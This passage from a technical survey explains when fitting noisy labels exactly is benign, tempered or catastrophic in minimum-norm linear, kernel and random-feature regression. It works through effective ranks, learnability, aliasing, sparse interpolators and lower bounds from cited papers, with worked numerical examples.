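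Suppose there are 100 examples, and the covariance has five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001. The weak directions have a total variance of 10, so r_0 is 15 and r_4 is 11, but r_5 is 10,000. With b set to 1 for illustration, k* is 5 and the noise term is σ²(0.05 + 0.01). Most of this error comes from estimating the five strong weights, which any regression would have to do. Using the weak directions to fit the noise in the 100 labels adds only 0.01σ².

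If k* is of order n, there is no such split. For each k up to a fixed fraction of n, the next direction still has a substantial share of the remaining variance. The fit absorbs enough noise along each of these directions to add about σ²/n to the test loss. Their number is proportional to n, so the total does not shrink as n grows.

### Which spectra are harmful

Bartlett and colleagues also work out which spectra make the noise term vanish. The table shows the main cases, with rough values for large n.

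| Variances | r_k | k* | Noise term divided by σ² | Effect of fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/4, 1/16, … | 4/3 | none | at least a constant | Harmful |
| 1/i² | k + 1.5 | bn | at least a constant | Harmful |
| 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) | k ln k | bn/ln n | 1/ln n | Vanishes very slowly |
| e^(−i) plus a small equal amount in each of p directions, adding up to 1 | jumps once the floor dominates | ln n | (ln n)/n + n/p | Vanishes if p/n → ∞ |
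| Equal in p directions | p − k | 0 | n/p | Vanishes if p/n → ∞ |

The first three rows have infinitely many directions. For variances of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. It is harmful for any α > 1, such as variances of 1/i^1.1, though the size of the loss depends on α. Any slower decay gives an infinite total variance, which the set-up excludes. So in infinite dimensions with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting requires variances that fall only just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the loss improves slowly with more data, since 1/ln n is 0.14 for a thousand examples and 0.07 for a million.

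Benign overfitting occurs under much broader conditions in finite dimensions. In the fourth row, the original variances decay exponentially, which would make overfitting harmful, but adding a small amount of independent noise to every feature makes it benign if two conditions hold. The number of directions must grow faster than n, and the total variance of the added noise must be small compared with n but not exponentially small. If the total is too large, the noise obscures the signal. If it is exponentially small, the number of directions whose original variance exceeds the noise variance is proportional to n, so k* is again of order n. On this evidence, Bartlett and colleagues regard a very large but finite number of features, with constant or slowly falling variances, as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

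The table covers only the noise, so its last row does not amount to benign overfitting: with equal variances, the loss of signal remains.

### Which parts of the signal the model loses

The signal bound of Bartlett and colleagues holds for every θ* of a given length, so it reflects the worst case. It is a constant times |θ*|²λ_1 times the largest of √(r_0/n), r_0/n and a term for the failure probability. In the example with five strong directions and n = 100, √(r_0/n) is 0.39. If θ* lies along a strong direction, the actual loss is about forty times smaller.

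Tsigler and Bartlett later applied the same split to ridge regression with any penalty, including zero. Further work on this approach has produced upper and lower bounds that match, up to constants, for every covariance, target and penalty, according to Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*. The effective penalty λ⋆ that described one strong direction gives a simple picture of the signal loss. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, restate the standard approximation to the excess risk:

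excess risk ≈ [ Σ λ_iθ_i² · (λ⋆/(λ_i + λ⋆))² + σ²v ] / (1 − v),

where θ_i is the component of θ* in direction i and v is the sum of (λ_i/(λ_i + λ⋆))² divided by n.

If λ_i is far below λ⋆, the model loses almost all of the signal in that direction, which adds about λ_iθ_i² to the error. If λ_i is far above λ⋆, the added error is only about λ⋆²θ_i²/λ_i. The model therefore recovers most of a target's signal if most of the target's variance comes from directions with eigenvalues well above λ⋆. When the eigenvalues split clearly into a strong group and a weak group, λ⋆ is roughly the total variance of the weak directions divided by n.

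The fractions λ_i/(λ_i + λ⋆) must add up to n, so more examples lower λ⋆ and the model learns weaker directions. The next table applies the approximation to the five strong and 10,000 weak directions, with a θ* of length 1 along one strong direction. The last column is σ²(k*/n + n/R_(k*)) with b = 1.

| n | λ⋆ | Strong weight recovered | Signal loss | Noise term | Effective-rank formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
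| 10 | 1.28 | 44% | 0.35 | 0.11σ² | 0.22σ² (k* = 0) |
| 100 | 0.104 | 91% | 0.009 | 0.053σ² | 0.06σ² (k* = 5) |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.116σ² | 0.105σ² (k* = 5) |

As n grows from 10 to 100, k* rises from 0 to 5 and the model starts to learn the strong directions properly. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, it has little left to learn in those directions but must fit ten times as many noisy labels using the same 10,000 weak directions, so with σ² = 1 the excess risk roughly doubles. The risk is starting to rise towards its peak at n = p, which is still far from n = 1,000.

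The same approximation holds with a ridge penalty, except that λ⋆ is larger. For 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, a penalty that raises λ⋆ back to 0.1 reduces the excess risk from 0.116 to about 0.013.

### A lower limit for every interpolator

The harm described so far belongs to the minimum-norm interpolator, so another way of fitting the labels might do better. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculate how much better. Every interpolator satisfies Xθ = Xθ* + ε, so its error e = θ − θ* satisfies Xe = ε. The smallest possible excess risk is the minimum of eᵀΣe under this constraint, which is

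εᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ε.

For Gaussian features, XΣ^(−1/2) has independent standard Gaussian entries whatever Σ is, so the average of this minimum is σ²n/(p − n − 1), the same as the noise term for equal variances. No interpolator can have a lower average, even one that uses the true weights. With 100 examples, this lower bound is 0.11σ² for 1,000 features and 0.01σ² for 10,000. Muthukumar and colleagues prove similar lower bounds for other sub-Gaussian features, and a bound weaker by a factor of ln n for bounded features such as sines and cosines.

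If p grows only in proportion to n, overfitting noisy labels is therefore never benign, whatever the covariance and however the interpolator is chosen. But if p is infinite, the limit for Gaussian features is zero, so the harm from variances of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on comes from the preference for small weights, which puts most of the noise on the strongest directions. The best interpolator is only a benchmark, because finding it requires knowing θ*.

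### Aliases: how the signal spreads

Muthukumar and colleagues also use a concrete example to show where signal and noise go. Their features are waves of increasing frequency on the interval from 0 to 1, and the n training inputs are evenly spaced. At these inputs, waves of frequency n, 2n, 3n and so on all take the same values as the constant function. Functions that match at every sampled point are called aliases. Each of the n lowest frequencies has its own group of aliases, and the members of a group are indistinguishable on the training data.

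Each group behaves like the one-example problem. The minimum-norm solution divides what the group must fit among its members in proportion to their variances. If a group has 100 members of equal variance, and the true signal is a multiple of the lowest frequency, the model gives that frequency 1 per cent of its true weight. The other 99 per cent goes to the aliases, which match the signal at the training points and differ from it elsewhere. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "bleeding" of the signal. The same division reduces the group's contribution to the noise term to 1 per cent. With variances 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, the lowest frequency keeps 75 per cent of its weight, but the noise contribution falls only to 60 per cent.

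So no single pattern of variances within a group works well for both signal and noise. Benign overfitting needs two kinds of groups: a few that contain the signal, each dominated by its one true frequency, and many others that spread the noise over many aliases. The number of dominated groups must grow more slowly than n, just as k*/n must go to zero in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Choosing the variances therefore means assuming in advance where the signal lies. In one illustration with 500 examples and 11,000 features, a strong preference for low frequencies approximates a step function well, and the fit gets worse as the preference weakens.

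Muthukumar and colleagues show that ridge regression is equivalent to minimum-norm interpolation with n additional features, one for each training example, that are always zero on new data. Noise absorbed by these features therefore doesn't affect predictions on new data. Ordinary low-variance features can also absorb noise, but it still has a small effect on predictions because those features are small rather than zero on new data. The additional features also draw weight away from the true signal, so a ridge penalty cannot prevent bleeding.

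### Sparse interpolators

When only a few of the true weights are nonzero, one can look for an interpolator that uses few features, usually by minimising the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights) instead of their squared length. This keeps the signal concentrated on the right features, but it does a poor job of limiting the harm that label noise does to test loss. An ℓ1 interpolator generally uses only n features, however large p is, so it has to fit n noisy labels with n weights.

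The freedom to pick the best n out of p features helps only a little. Muthukumar and colleagues bound how large the singular values of any such n × n submatrix can be, and hence how small the weights can be. For Gaussian features of variance 1, the excess risk from noise is, with high probability, at least about

σ²/(2 + 2√ln(p/n))².

With 1,000 examples and a million features, this bound is 0.019σ², about 19 times the noise term of the minimum-norm interpolator. The ratio grows with p because the bound falls with the logarithm of p/n, while the noise term falls with p/n. The same bound applies to a greedy method that adds one feature at a time until it fits every label.

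The sparse and minimum-norm solutions thus have opposite weaknesses, and Muthukumar and colleagues combine them. Their hybrid first estimates the signal with a sparse method that does not interpolate, then fits the residuals with the minimum-norm solution. For k nonzero weights and equal variances, its excess risk is of order σ²(k ln(p/k)/n + n/p), which is the best possible order for any interpolator. In practice, only the first step helps estimate the signal. The second step adds error and serves only to make the model fit the labels exactly.

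The ℓq norms with q between 1 and 2, in which the weights enter with the power q, lie between the two extremes. Adamczak and colleagues note that mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent, reaches the minimum-ℓq interpolator when it starts from zero. They prove that this interpolator overfits benignly under conditions that resemble those for the ordinary case, except that the effective rank uses higher powers of the variances, which makes any uneven spectrum count as steeper. For variances i^(−α), their conditions allow decay up to α = 2(q − 1)/q. This limit is 1 for q = 2, about 0.67 for q = 1.5 and about 0.18 for q = 1.1, so the conditions require a flatter spectrum as q approaches 1. They are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a steeper spectrum may still be harmless.

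The mechanism is different when all variances are equal and only one weight is nonzero. For p = n², earlier work that Adamczak and colleagues summarise shows that minimum-ℓq-norm interpolation with q slightly above 1 has excess risk close to order σ²/n, whereas with q = 1 the excess risk is of order σ²/ln n.

### How fragile the conditions are

The covariance is rarely known exactly, and it changes when someone adds features or processes them differently. Imanov and colleagues study which changes preserve benign overfitting, and first show that a small change can destroy it. They start with one direction of variance 1 and n² weak directions of variance 1/n² each, for which the noise term vanishes as n grows. They then raise n of the weak directions to variance 1/n. This changes only one in n of the weak directions, and no eigenvalue by more than 1/n. But the raised directions now hold half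 of the total weak variance, so they take up much of the noise, and the noise term tends to 0.17σ². In simulations with 240 examples and 57,600 features, it was about 0.18σ².

Conversely, large changes to a few eigenvalues can be harmless. Imanov and colleagues prove that altering k directions changes v, the quantity that fixes the noise term, by at most 3k/n, however large the changes are. In their simulations with 200 examples, multiplying the variance of a few directions by enormous factors moved v by only about k/n. This is because an eigenvalue affects the noise term more the closer it is to λ⋆ on a logarithmic scale. If the eigenvalue is far above λ⋆, the model already learns that direction, and increasing its variance has almost no further effect. If it is far below, the direction absorbs too little noise to matter unless a number of such directions proportional to n change together.

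The 3k/n bound covers only the noise. Changing a single direction can still cause a large loss of signal, as happened when one strong direction of moderate variance was added to an equal-variance background. Imanov and colleagues give a separate bound for the signal, which depends on how much of the signal the change moves across λ⋆.

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, consider two blocks of features that describe the same examples, such as readings from two sensors. If each block on its own satisfies the three conditions of Bartlett and colleagues (r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_(k*) all tend to zero), then the merged features satisfy them too, however the two blocks are correlated.

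But a block can overfit benignly without meeting these conditions, and then the guarantee fails. Liu and Xia construct two blocks, each with vanishing excess risk, whose merger has an excess risk of at least 1/2 with probability tending to one. In their construction, the label depends mainly on a small difference between the two blocks. Even the best predictor from either block alone is almost useless, so the interpolator easily matches it. Together the blocks determine the label exactly, but only through a direction of very low variance, which the minimum-norm solution does not use. By the approximation above, the merged model has a loss of about 1, the same as each separate model. Merging lowers the best achievable loss but leaves the model's loss about the same, so "harmful" here means that the model fails to use the information gained by merging.

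A second construction by Liu and Xia does raise the loss. The second block is a copy of the first with independent noise added to its features. The total variance of this noise tends to zero but is concentrated on a number of directions proportional to n. As in the example of Imanov and colleagues, these directions take up a constant share of the label noise, and both the second block and the merged features overfit harmfully.

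### Assumptions and gaps

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features are a rotated and rescaled list of independent random numbers whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian (the sub-Gaussian condition). For q = 2, a later theorem by Adamczak and colleagues weakens the tail condition to slightly more than four finite moments for the features and four for the noise. It still assumes independent coordinates, which is the harder condition to meet. Features that are many functions of a few inputs, as in kernel regression and random-feature models, cannot meet it. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to the linear approximation of a very wide neural network.

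An experiment by Imanov and colleagues shows that this can matter. They computed 3,000 random ReLU features of handwritten-digit images and fitted pure noise with 300 examples. The approximation gave a noise term of 1.1σ², and simulation gave about 1.3σ². They then multiplied the variance of the 20 strongest directions by a large factor. The approximation predicted no change, but the simulated noise term rose to about 3.4σ². The spectrum near λ⋆ had not changed, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues could have predicted the rise. Imanov and colleagues attribute it to dependence between the strong and weak directions in real data.

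Another limitation is that the theorem gives no values for b, c or the fraction of n that limits k*, only a guarantee that they exist. Liu and Xia prove that the choice of b does not affect whether the three conditions hold in the limit. For a particular data set it does matter, since a direction may count as learned under one value of b and as noise-absorbing under another. The bounds can therefore show how the noise term changes with the spectrum or with n, but they cannot show that a given model's excess risk is below, say, 0.1.

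There is also a gap between the conditions on the signal. For an arbitrary θ*, it is enough that r_0/n tends to zero, but the lower bound proves harm for some θ* only when r_0 is at least of order n log r_0. The harmful merger of two benign blocks falls in this logarithmic gap. A bound that depends on θ* closes the gap for a known target, but in practice the target is unknown.

The largest gap in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is in the harmful cases. When k* is of order n, the theorem bounds the excess risk from below by a constant times σ² but gives no upper bound. Variances of 1/i² and of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on both fall into this category. The excess risk could level off at a modest value for one and grow without bound as n increases for the other, and the theorem would not distinguish them.

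## Large-sample limits: how bad the harm becomes

Where the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives no upper bound, one can measure the harm by keeping the spectrum fixed and calculating the limit of the loss as n goes to infinity. The calculation that Mallinar and colleagues use gives different results for the two spectra that the theorem does not distinguish. When the variances are 1/i², the loss levels off at 2σ². When they are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, it keeps growing, roughly in proportion to n.

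### The loss at a given sample size

The calculation starts from the same approximation that Imanov and colleagues use, rearranged to give the whole population loss. Let κ stand for the effective penalty λ⋆, the number for which the fractions

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

add up to n. Mallinar and colleagues call L_i, the share of the true weight that the model recovers in direction i, the learnability of that direction. κ works as a threshold, since the learnability is near 1 for variances far above κ, near 0 far below it and one half at κ itself. If s_i = λ_iθ_i² is the part of the target's variance that lies along direction i, then

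population loss ≈ E_0 · [Σ (1 − L_i)² s_i + σ²], where E_0 = n/(n − Σ L_i²).

The bracketed sum is the signal the model misses. The factor E_0 multiplies both the missed signal and the noise, and depends only on the spectrum and n.

With n examples, the learnabilities sum to n, and E_0 depends on how the spectrum distributes that total. The table takes n = 100 and divides the total equally among a number of directions.

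| Directions sharing the units | Learnability of each | Sum of squares | E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 90.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | infinite |

These are the values for equal variances, where E_0 = p/(p − n), and the last row is the peak at the interpolation threshold. For an unequal spectrum it helps to use the fact that the learnabilities sum to n, which turns the definition into

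E_0 = n / Σ L_i(1 − L_i).

Directions that the model ignores or fully learns contribute nothing to this sum, so E_0 is large when there are few partly learned directions compared with the number of examples.

When the spectrum is fixed and has finite total variance, κ falls to zero as n grows, so the learnability of every direction with nonzero variance tends to 1. The missed signal therefore tends to zero, provided that any weight the target puts on zero-variance directions is counted as noise. Only the noise then contributes to the limiting loss, which is σ² times the limit of E_0.

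### Power laws: why the limit is ασ²

Suppose that λ_i = i^(−α) for some α above 1. The learnabilities are then L_i = 1/(1 + κi^α). For large n, κ is small and the L_i change slowly with i, so integrals can replace the sums. With x = κ^(1/α)·i,

Σ L_i ≈ κ^(−1/α) · A, where A = ∫ dx/(1 + x^α),

Σ L_i² ≈ κ^(−1/α) · B, where B = ∫ dx/(1 + x^α)²,

and both integrals run from zero to infinity. Since the learnabilities add up to n, κ^(−1/α) equals n/A, and the squares add up to nB/A. Integrating A by parts gives

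A = ∫ αx^α/(1 + x^α)² dx = α(A − B),

because x^α is (1 + x^α) − 1. Hence B/A = 1 − 1/α, the squared learnabilities sum to n(1 − 1/α), and

E_0 = n/(n − n(1 − 1/α)) = α.

Mallinar and colleagues prove the same limit by bounding the sum for κ between two integrals that differ by 1, a gap that becomes negligible as n grows. The loss tends to ασ² and the excess risk to (α − 1)σ².

For α = 2 and 100 examples, κ is about 0.00025. The learnability is 0.98 for direction 10, 0.5 for direction 64 and 0.09 for direction 200. With 10,000 examples, directions 1,000, 6,366 and 20,000 have these same values. The learnability profile stretches in proportion to n, so the number of partly learned directions stays a fixed fraction of n and E_0 stays at 2.

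For variances of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, the profile moves along the sequence as n grows but keeps the same width, so the sum of L_i(1 − L_i) stays at about 1/ln 4, or 0.72. E_0 is therefore about 1.4n. The formula gives a loss of roughly 140σ² for 100 examples and 1,400σ² for 1,000.

### The three regimes of a fixed spectrum

The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues covers three families of spectra for regression without a penalty.

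- If λ_i = 1/(i ln^α i) with α above 1, the loss tends to σ² and overfitting is benign.
- If λ_i = i^(−α) with α above 1, the loss tends to ασ² and overfitting is tempered.
- If the λ_i fall at least as fast as i^(−ln i), the loss tends to infinity and overfitting is catastrophic.

The benign family consists of spectra whose sum is only just finite, the same ones that Bartlett and colleagues found. The proof would also work for decay slower than i^(−ln i), as long as it is faster than every power law. The theorem also shows that any fixed positive ridge penalty δ brings the loss to σ², whatever the spectrum. The penalty keeps κ from falling below δ/n, which for large n is far above the variance of the n-th direction, so the model learns far fewer than n directions and E_0 tends to 1.

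Overfitting is tempered with the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/w), and catastrophic with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/w²). The bandwidth w sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. For inputs that fill a d-dimensional region, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall like i^(−(1 + 1/d)), a power law with α = 1 + 1/d. The excess risk is therefore σ²/d, which is half the noise variance in two dimensions and a tenth of it in ten. The kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks in lazy training has the same eigenvalue decay when the inputs lie on a sphere, so the same result applies. Other activation functions can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

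In d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall like exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law, so its loss grows without bound as n increases. The growth is very slow when d is large. If the eigenvalues were exactly exp(−i^(2/d)), E_0 would grow like (2/d)·n^(2/d). This equals n in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions E_0 would not reach 10 until n was about 300 million.

Mallinar and colleagues checked these predictions on synthetic data. In one experiment they generated 10,000 independent Gaussian features, the i-th with variance i^(−α), added noise of variance 1 to a known linear target, and measured the loss on 3,000 fresh examples. As the training sample grew, the loss approached α for each exponent they tried, and it was already close at 1,024 examples.

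Another experiment used inputs drawn uniformly at random from a sphere and labels of pure noise with variance 1, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. The Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1 approached zero error as the sample size n grew. The Laplace kernel without a penalty levelled off at a positive error, and the Gaussian kernel without a penalty eventually diverged. Raising the input dimension lowered the Gaussian kernel's error at a given n and delayed its divergence. On a sphere of 1,000 dimensions, the divergence had not begun at a million examples. A kernel that is catastrophic in the limit can therefore look harmless at practical sample sizes.

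### The cost relative to the best ridge model

Zhou and colleagues prove in a few lines that E_0 is also an upper bound on the cost of overfitting, which is the interpolator's loss divided by the loss of the best ridge model fitted to the same data.

Raising the ridge penalty raises κ, which lowers every learnability, so the missed signal can only grow. Every ridge model therefore has a loss of at least σ² plus the signal that the interpolator misses. This sum equals the interpolator's loss divided by E_0, so the interpolator's loss is at most E_0 times that of any ridge model. This bound holds for any target, including targets that the features cannot express.

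The ratio of the interpolator's test loss to the best ridge model's is exactly E_0 when the labels are pure noise, because the best ridge model then has an infinite penalty and a loss of σ². In general the ratio is at least E_0σ² divided by the best ridge model's loss, so it also approaches E_0 whenever that loss approaches the lowest possible, σ². In other cases E_0 can be a loose upper bound. With 100 examples, 110 equal-variance features and a strong signal, E_0 is 11, but the interpolator's loss was only about 2.4 times the best ridge model's, which was itself far above σ².

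The bound also explains why no penalty would reduce the infinite loss in the case of one strong direction. One direction among very many hardly changes E_0, which is 1.01 at 100 features per example.

Zhou and colleagues also bound E_0 through the effective ranks. For any k below n with k + r_k above n,

E_0 ≤ 1 / [(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + r_k))].

Unlike the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, this bound has no unspecified constants. For the spectrum with five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001, with k = 5 and 100 examples, the bound is 1.063 and the formula gives 1.053. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.117 and the formula gives 1.116.

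For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, their bounds show that the type of overfitting depends on the limit of k/r_k as k grows. Here r_k is the effective number of directions that share the variance left after removing the k directions of highest variance. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. This settles a question that Mallinar and colleagues left open, whether their three families represent all spectra that decay more slowly than, as fast as, or faster than power laws.

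| Variances | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Limit of E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln² i) | k ln k | 0 | 1 |
| i^(−1.1) | 10k | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1/i² | k | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/16, … | 4/3 | infinite | infinite |

### How much of this is proved

The theorems of both groups are exact statements about the formula for the loss, but they don't prove that the formula gives the loss of a real model, because its derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. The crucial assumption, which physicists call universality, is that independent Gaussian numbers with the same variances could replace the true features without changing the average loss.

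Zhou and colleagues describe two settings in which others have since justified the formula for linear regression. Hastie and colleagues, and Francis Bach in a 2023 paper, prove it in the limit where n and the number of directions in each range of variance grow in proportion. Cheng and Montanari's 2022 theorem, which Montanari's lecture uses, covers a fixed spectrum and bounds the formula's error by a quantity that shrinks with n. It requires well-concentrated feature vectors.

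A kernel's features are all functions of the same d inputs, so they are far from independent, and Mallinar and colleagues say that universality needs checking for each kernel. It fails for the Laplace kernel in one dimension. They note that this kernel's interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring points as n grows. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the fitted noise is then (1 − t) times one noise term plus t times the other. Its variance is ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages (2/3)σ² over the interval, while the formula predicts σ². The formula therefore correctly predicts that this kernel is tempered but overstates the harm by half. In their experiments on spheres, the excess risk fell like 1/d, but they could not tell whether it approached σ²/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d.

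A separate line of work also proves that such kernels never overfit benignly in fixed dimension, using distances between the training points instead of the formula.

### Lower bounds from distances between training points

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves that, for odd input dimension d, the excess risk of Laplace-kernel interpolation stays above a positive constant as n grows, with probability tending to 1. The inputs lie in a ball, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The labels are a smooth function that is not identically zero, plus noise of +1 or −1. The constant depends on d, and the bound holds for all bandwidths at once, so tuning the bandwidth on the data cannot bring the excess risk to zero.

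Their argument compares the bandwidth with the typical distance between neighbouring points, which is of order n^(−1/d).

If the kernel is at least about as wide as this distance, the fitted function cannot change much over a small fraction of the distance. The function passes through the noisy label at every training point, so its error there is exactly 1. Around each point, it must then also be wrong throughout a small ball whose volume is of order 1/n. Together, the n balls fill a fixed share of the space.

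If the kernel is much narrower than the distance between neighboring training points, the fitted function consists of a small bump at each training point and is close to zero in between. Fitting the noise then adds little to the test loss, but the function also misses f. The hardest part of the proof is showing that, for every bandwidth, either the fitted noise does harm or the function misses f. If f is zero everywhere, a very narrow kernel avoids both problems, so the theorem excludes that case.

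Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extends the result to more kernels and to even dimensions. A Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives up to some order s have a finite average size. For each kernel he studies, the length of the weight vector is given by such an average of squared derivatives. His theorem holds for s between d/2 and 3d/4 and any bandwidth below 1. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so the theorem covers it when d is above 2. The method fails for smoother kernels because, once s exceeds d, the length of the interpolator depends on the closest pair of training points instead of the average distance between neighbours, and the bounds become too weak. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are harmful too, but his proof does not cover the Gaussian kernel.

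*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) simplifies the inputs by placing them on an evenly spaced grid. It uses a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Gaussian or Laplace kernel. In this setting, if the true function is non-zero, the interpolator does not approach it as the sample grows, whatever the bandwidth.

When the training inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid that wraps around at the edges, fitted noise adds at most σ² to the test loss. The features are then waves, which fall into the n groups of aliases that Muthukumar and colleagues describe, and each group adds at most σ²/n to the noise term. For such periodic features, the unbounded loss of the Gaussian kernel can only come from unevenly spaced inputs.

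These results all concern the single function of smallest norm. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove harm for every interpolator that comes near the minimum. Their norm adds up the sizes of all derivatives up to order k, where the size of a derivative is the p-th root of the integral of its p-th power. Let γ be the factor by which an interpolator's norm may exceed the smallest possible. With high probability over the training set, and for every interpolator within this factor, the excess risk is at least

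C · γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where the constant C does not depend on n. The theorem requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. For p = 2 this is the range that Buchholz covers. The theorem also allows other values of p, noise whose size varies with the input, and many loss functions besides the squared error. It assumes that the inputs have a density bounded above and below on a bounded region, that extreme labels are rare, and that the best predictor is itself in the Sobolev space.

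In their proof, Karhadkar and colleagues first construct an interpolator by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point, which shows that the minimum norm cannot be very large. They then show that many training points have substantial noise and no close neighbours. Finally, they show that an interpolator with a norm near the minimum cannot change quickly enough to return to the right value close to these points, so it is wrong in a ball around each.

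The result depends on the lower limit on k. If k is below d/p, a function can have an arbitrarily tall and narrow spike that adds almost nothing to its norm, so a small norm does not restrict its value at single points. The upper limit seems to come from the method of proof. Straight-line interpolation in one dimension has k = 1 and p = 2, so k is above the upper limit of 0.75, but the excess risk is still (2/3)σ².

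### Kernels with spikes

All of these proofs rely on a fitted function that changes slowly near the training points. Mallinar and colleagues mention a kernel whose fitted function does not. It is any kernel with a constant δ added to K(x, x′) only when x and x′ are the same point. On the training data, this adds δ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, exactly as a ridge penalty of δ does. A new input differs from every training input, so its kernel values with them are unchanged, and the model makes the same prediction as ridge regression with the original kernel. The function jumps to the noisy labels only at the training inputs. This is the kernel version of how Muthukumar and colleagues describe ridge regression, using extra features that are always zero on new data.

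Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show in *Mind the spikes* that continuous kernels can do the same. Their "spiky-smooth" kernels add a sharp spike to a smooth kernel. The smooth part fits the target, and the spikes fit the noise. As n grows, the spikes must shrink faster than the distance between neighbouring points, so that they fill a vanishing share of the space. With 1,000 points in a unit square, for example, spikes of radius 0.001 cover about 0.3 per cent of the area. Haas and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of such kernels overfits benignly in any fixed dimension, with the loss falling at the best possible rate.

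*Mind the spikes* also proves a converse, that benign overfitting in fixed dimension is possible only if the derivatives of the fitted function are large enough. On this account, whether overfitting is benign depends on the smoothness of the fit, not the input dimension. The paper extends the result to neural networks using the kernels that describe very wide networks, and its experiments include networks that overfit low-dimensional data and still predict well.

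The bound of Karhadkar and colleagues closely matches this result. In three input dimensions with k = 2 and p = 2, which corresponds to the Laplace kernel, making the bumps around the training points 100 times narrower than the distance between neighbours raises the norm by a factor of about 10. The bound falls as γ^(−6), so it allows the excess risk to be a million times smaller, the same factor by which the volume of each bump shrinks. An interpolator can therefore be harmless in fixed dimension, but only if its norm is far above the minimum for an ordinary smooth kernel.

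The spikes do not make the model more accurate than ridge regression. Their height replaces the ridge penalty and needs the same tuning. The fitted function also has very steep slopes, which the mean squared error does not measure. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that, for bounded kernels, minimum-norm interpolation never converges in certain norms slightly stricter than the mean squared error.

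### Fixed and growing input dimension

Several theorems show that ordinary kernels without spikes can overfit benignly when the input dimension d grows with the sample size. These results are consistent with the lower bounds because the constants in those bounds depend on d. If the Laplace kernel's excess risk is of order σ²/d, it is positive in every fixed dimension but tends to zero as d grows.

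The difference comes from the distances between training points. In two dimensions, 1,000 points in a unit region are about 0.03 from their nearest neighbours, and this distance shrinks as points are added. In d dimensions the distance scales as n^(−1/d), which tends to 1 as d grows if n is only d^1.5, so the points never become close. The region where the fit follows a noisy label fills a negligible share of a high-dimensional space, since halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2^1000.

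The spectrum shows the same change. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, the eigenvalues form one block for each polynomial degree. The block of degree m contains about d^m directions, up to a constant. Zhou and colleagues consider sample sizes of order d^l, where l is not a whole number. With d = 1,000 input dimensions and d^1.5, or about 31,600, examples, the constant and linear functions supply 1,001 directions for the model to learn. The quadratic functions supply another 500,000 over which the noise can spread. One of their bounds, based on R_k, puts E_0 at no more than about 1.14. If n then grows to about 500,000 while d stays at 1,000, the quadratic directions no longer far outnumber the examples, and the loss can peak again. Zhou and colleagues derive this pattern of repeated peaks from their formula.

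High dimension reduces the harm from noise, but the model also learns less of the signal. When n is of order d^l, the loss tends to σ² plus the error from missing the whole part of the target of polynomial degree above l. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, show more generally that kernels that treat all input directions alike cannot learn a high-dimensional target unless it is a polynomial of low degree. These kernels include the Gaussian kernel and those of fully connected networks. In high dimension, an interpolator can thus be almost as good as the best ridge model while both miss most of a complicated target.

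Having many input coordinates also does not by itself make fitted noise harmless. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) study Gaussian inputs whose coordinates have variances proportional to j^(−α). They prove that for α above 1, the eigenvalues of polynomial inner-product kernels fall at the same rate as these variances, up to logarithmic factors, however many coordinates there are. By the formula for power laws, fitted noise would then multiply the loss by about α even with millions of coordinates, because a few of them hold most of the variance.

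## Random-feature regression: the number of features as a second source of error

Kernel regression corresponds to a random first layer of infinite width. A finite width p changes the problem in two ways. First, the covariance of the features depends on the random weights, so two models of the same width can have different losses on the same data. Second, p features can express only some functions of the input, so the part of the target that the best weights on those features miss, g(x), acts as extra label noise, as omitted features did in the linear case.

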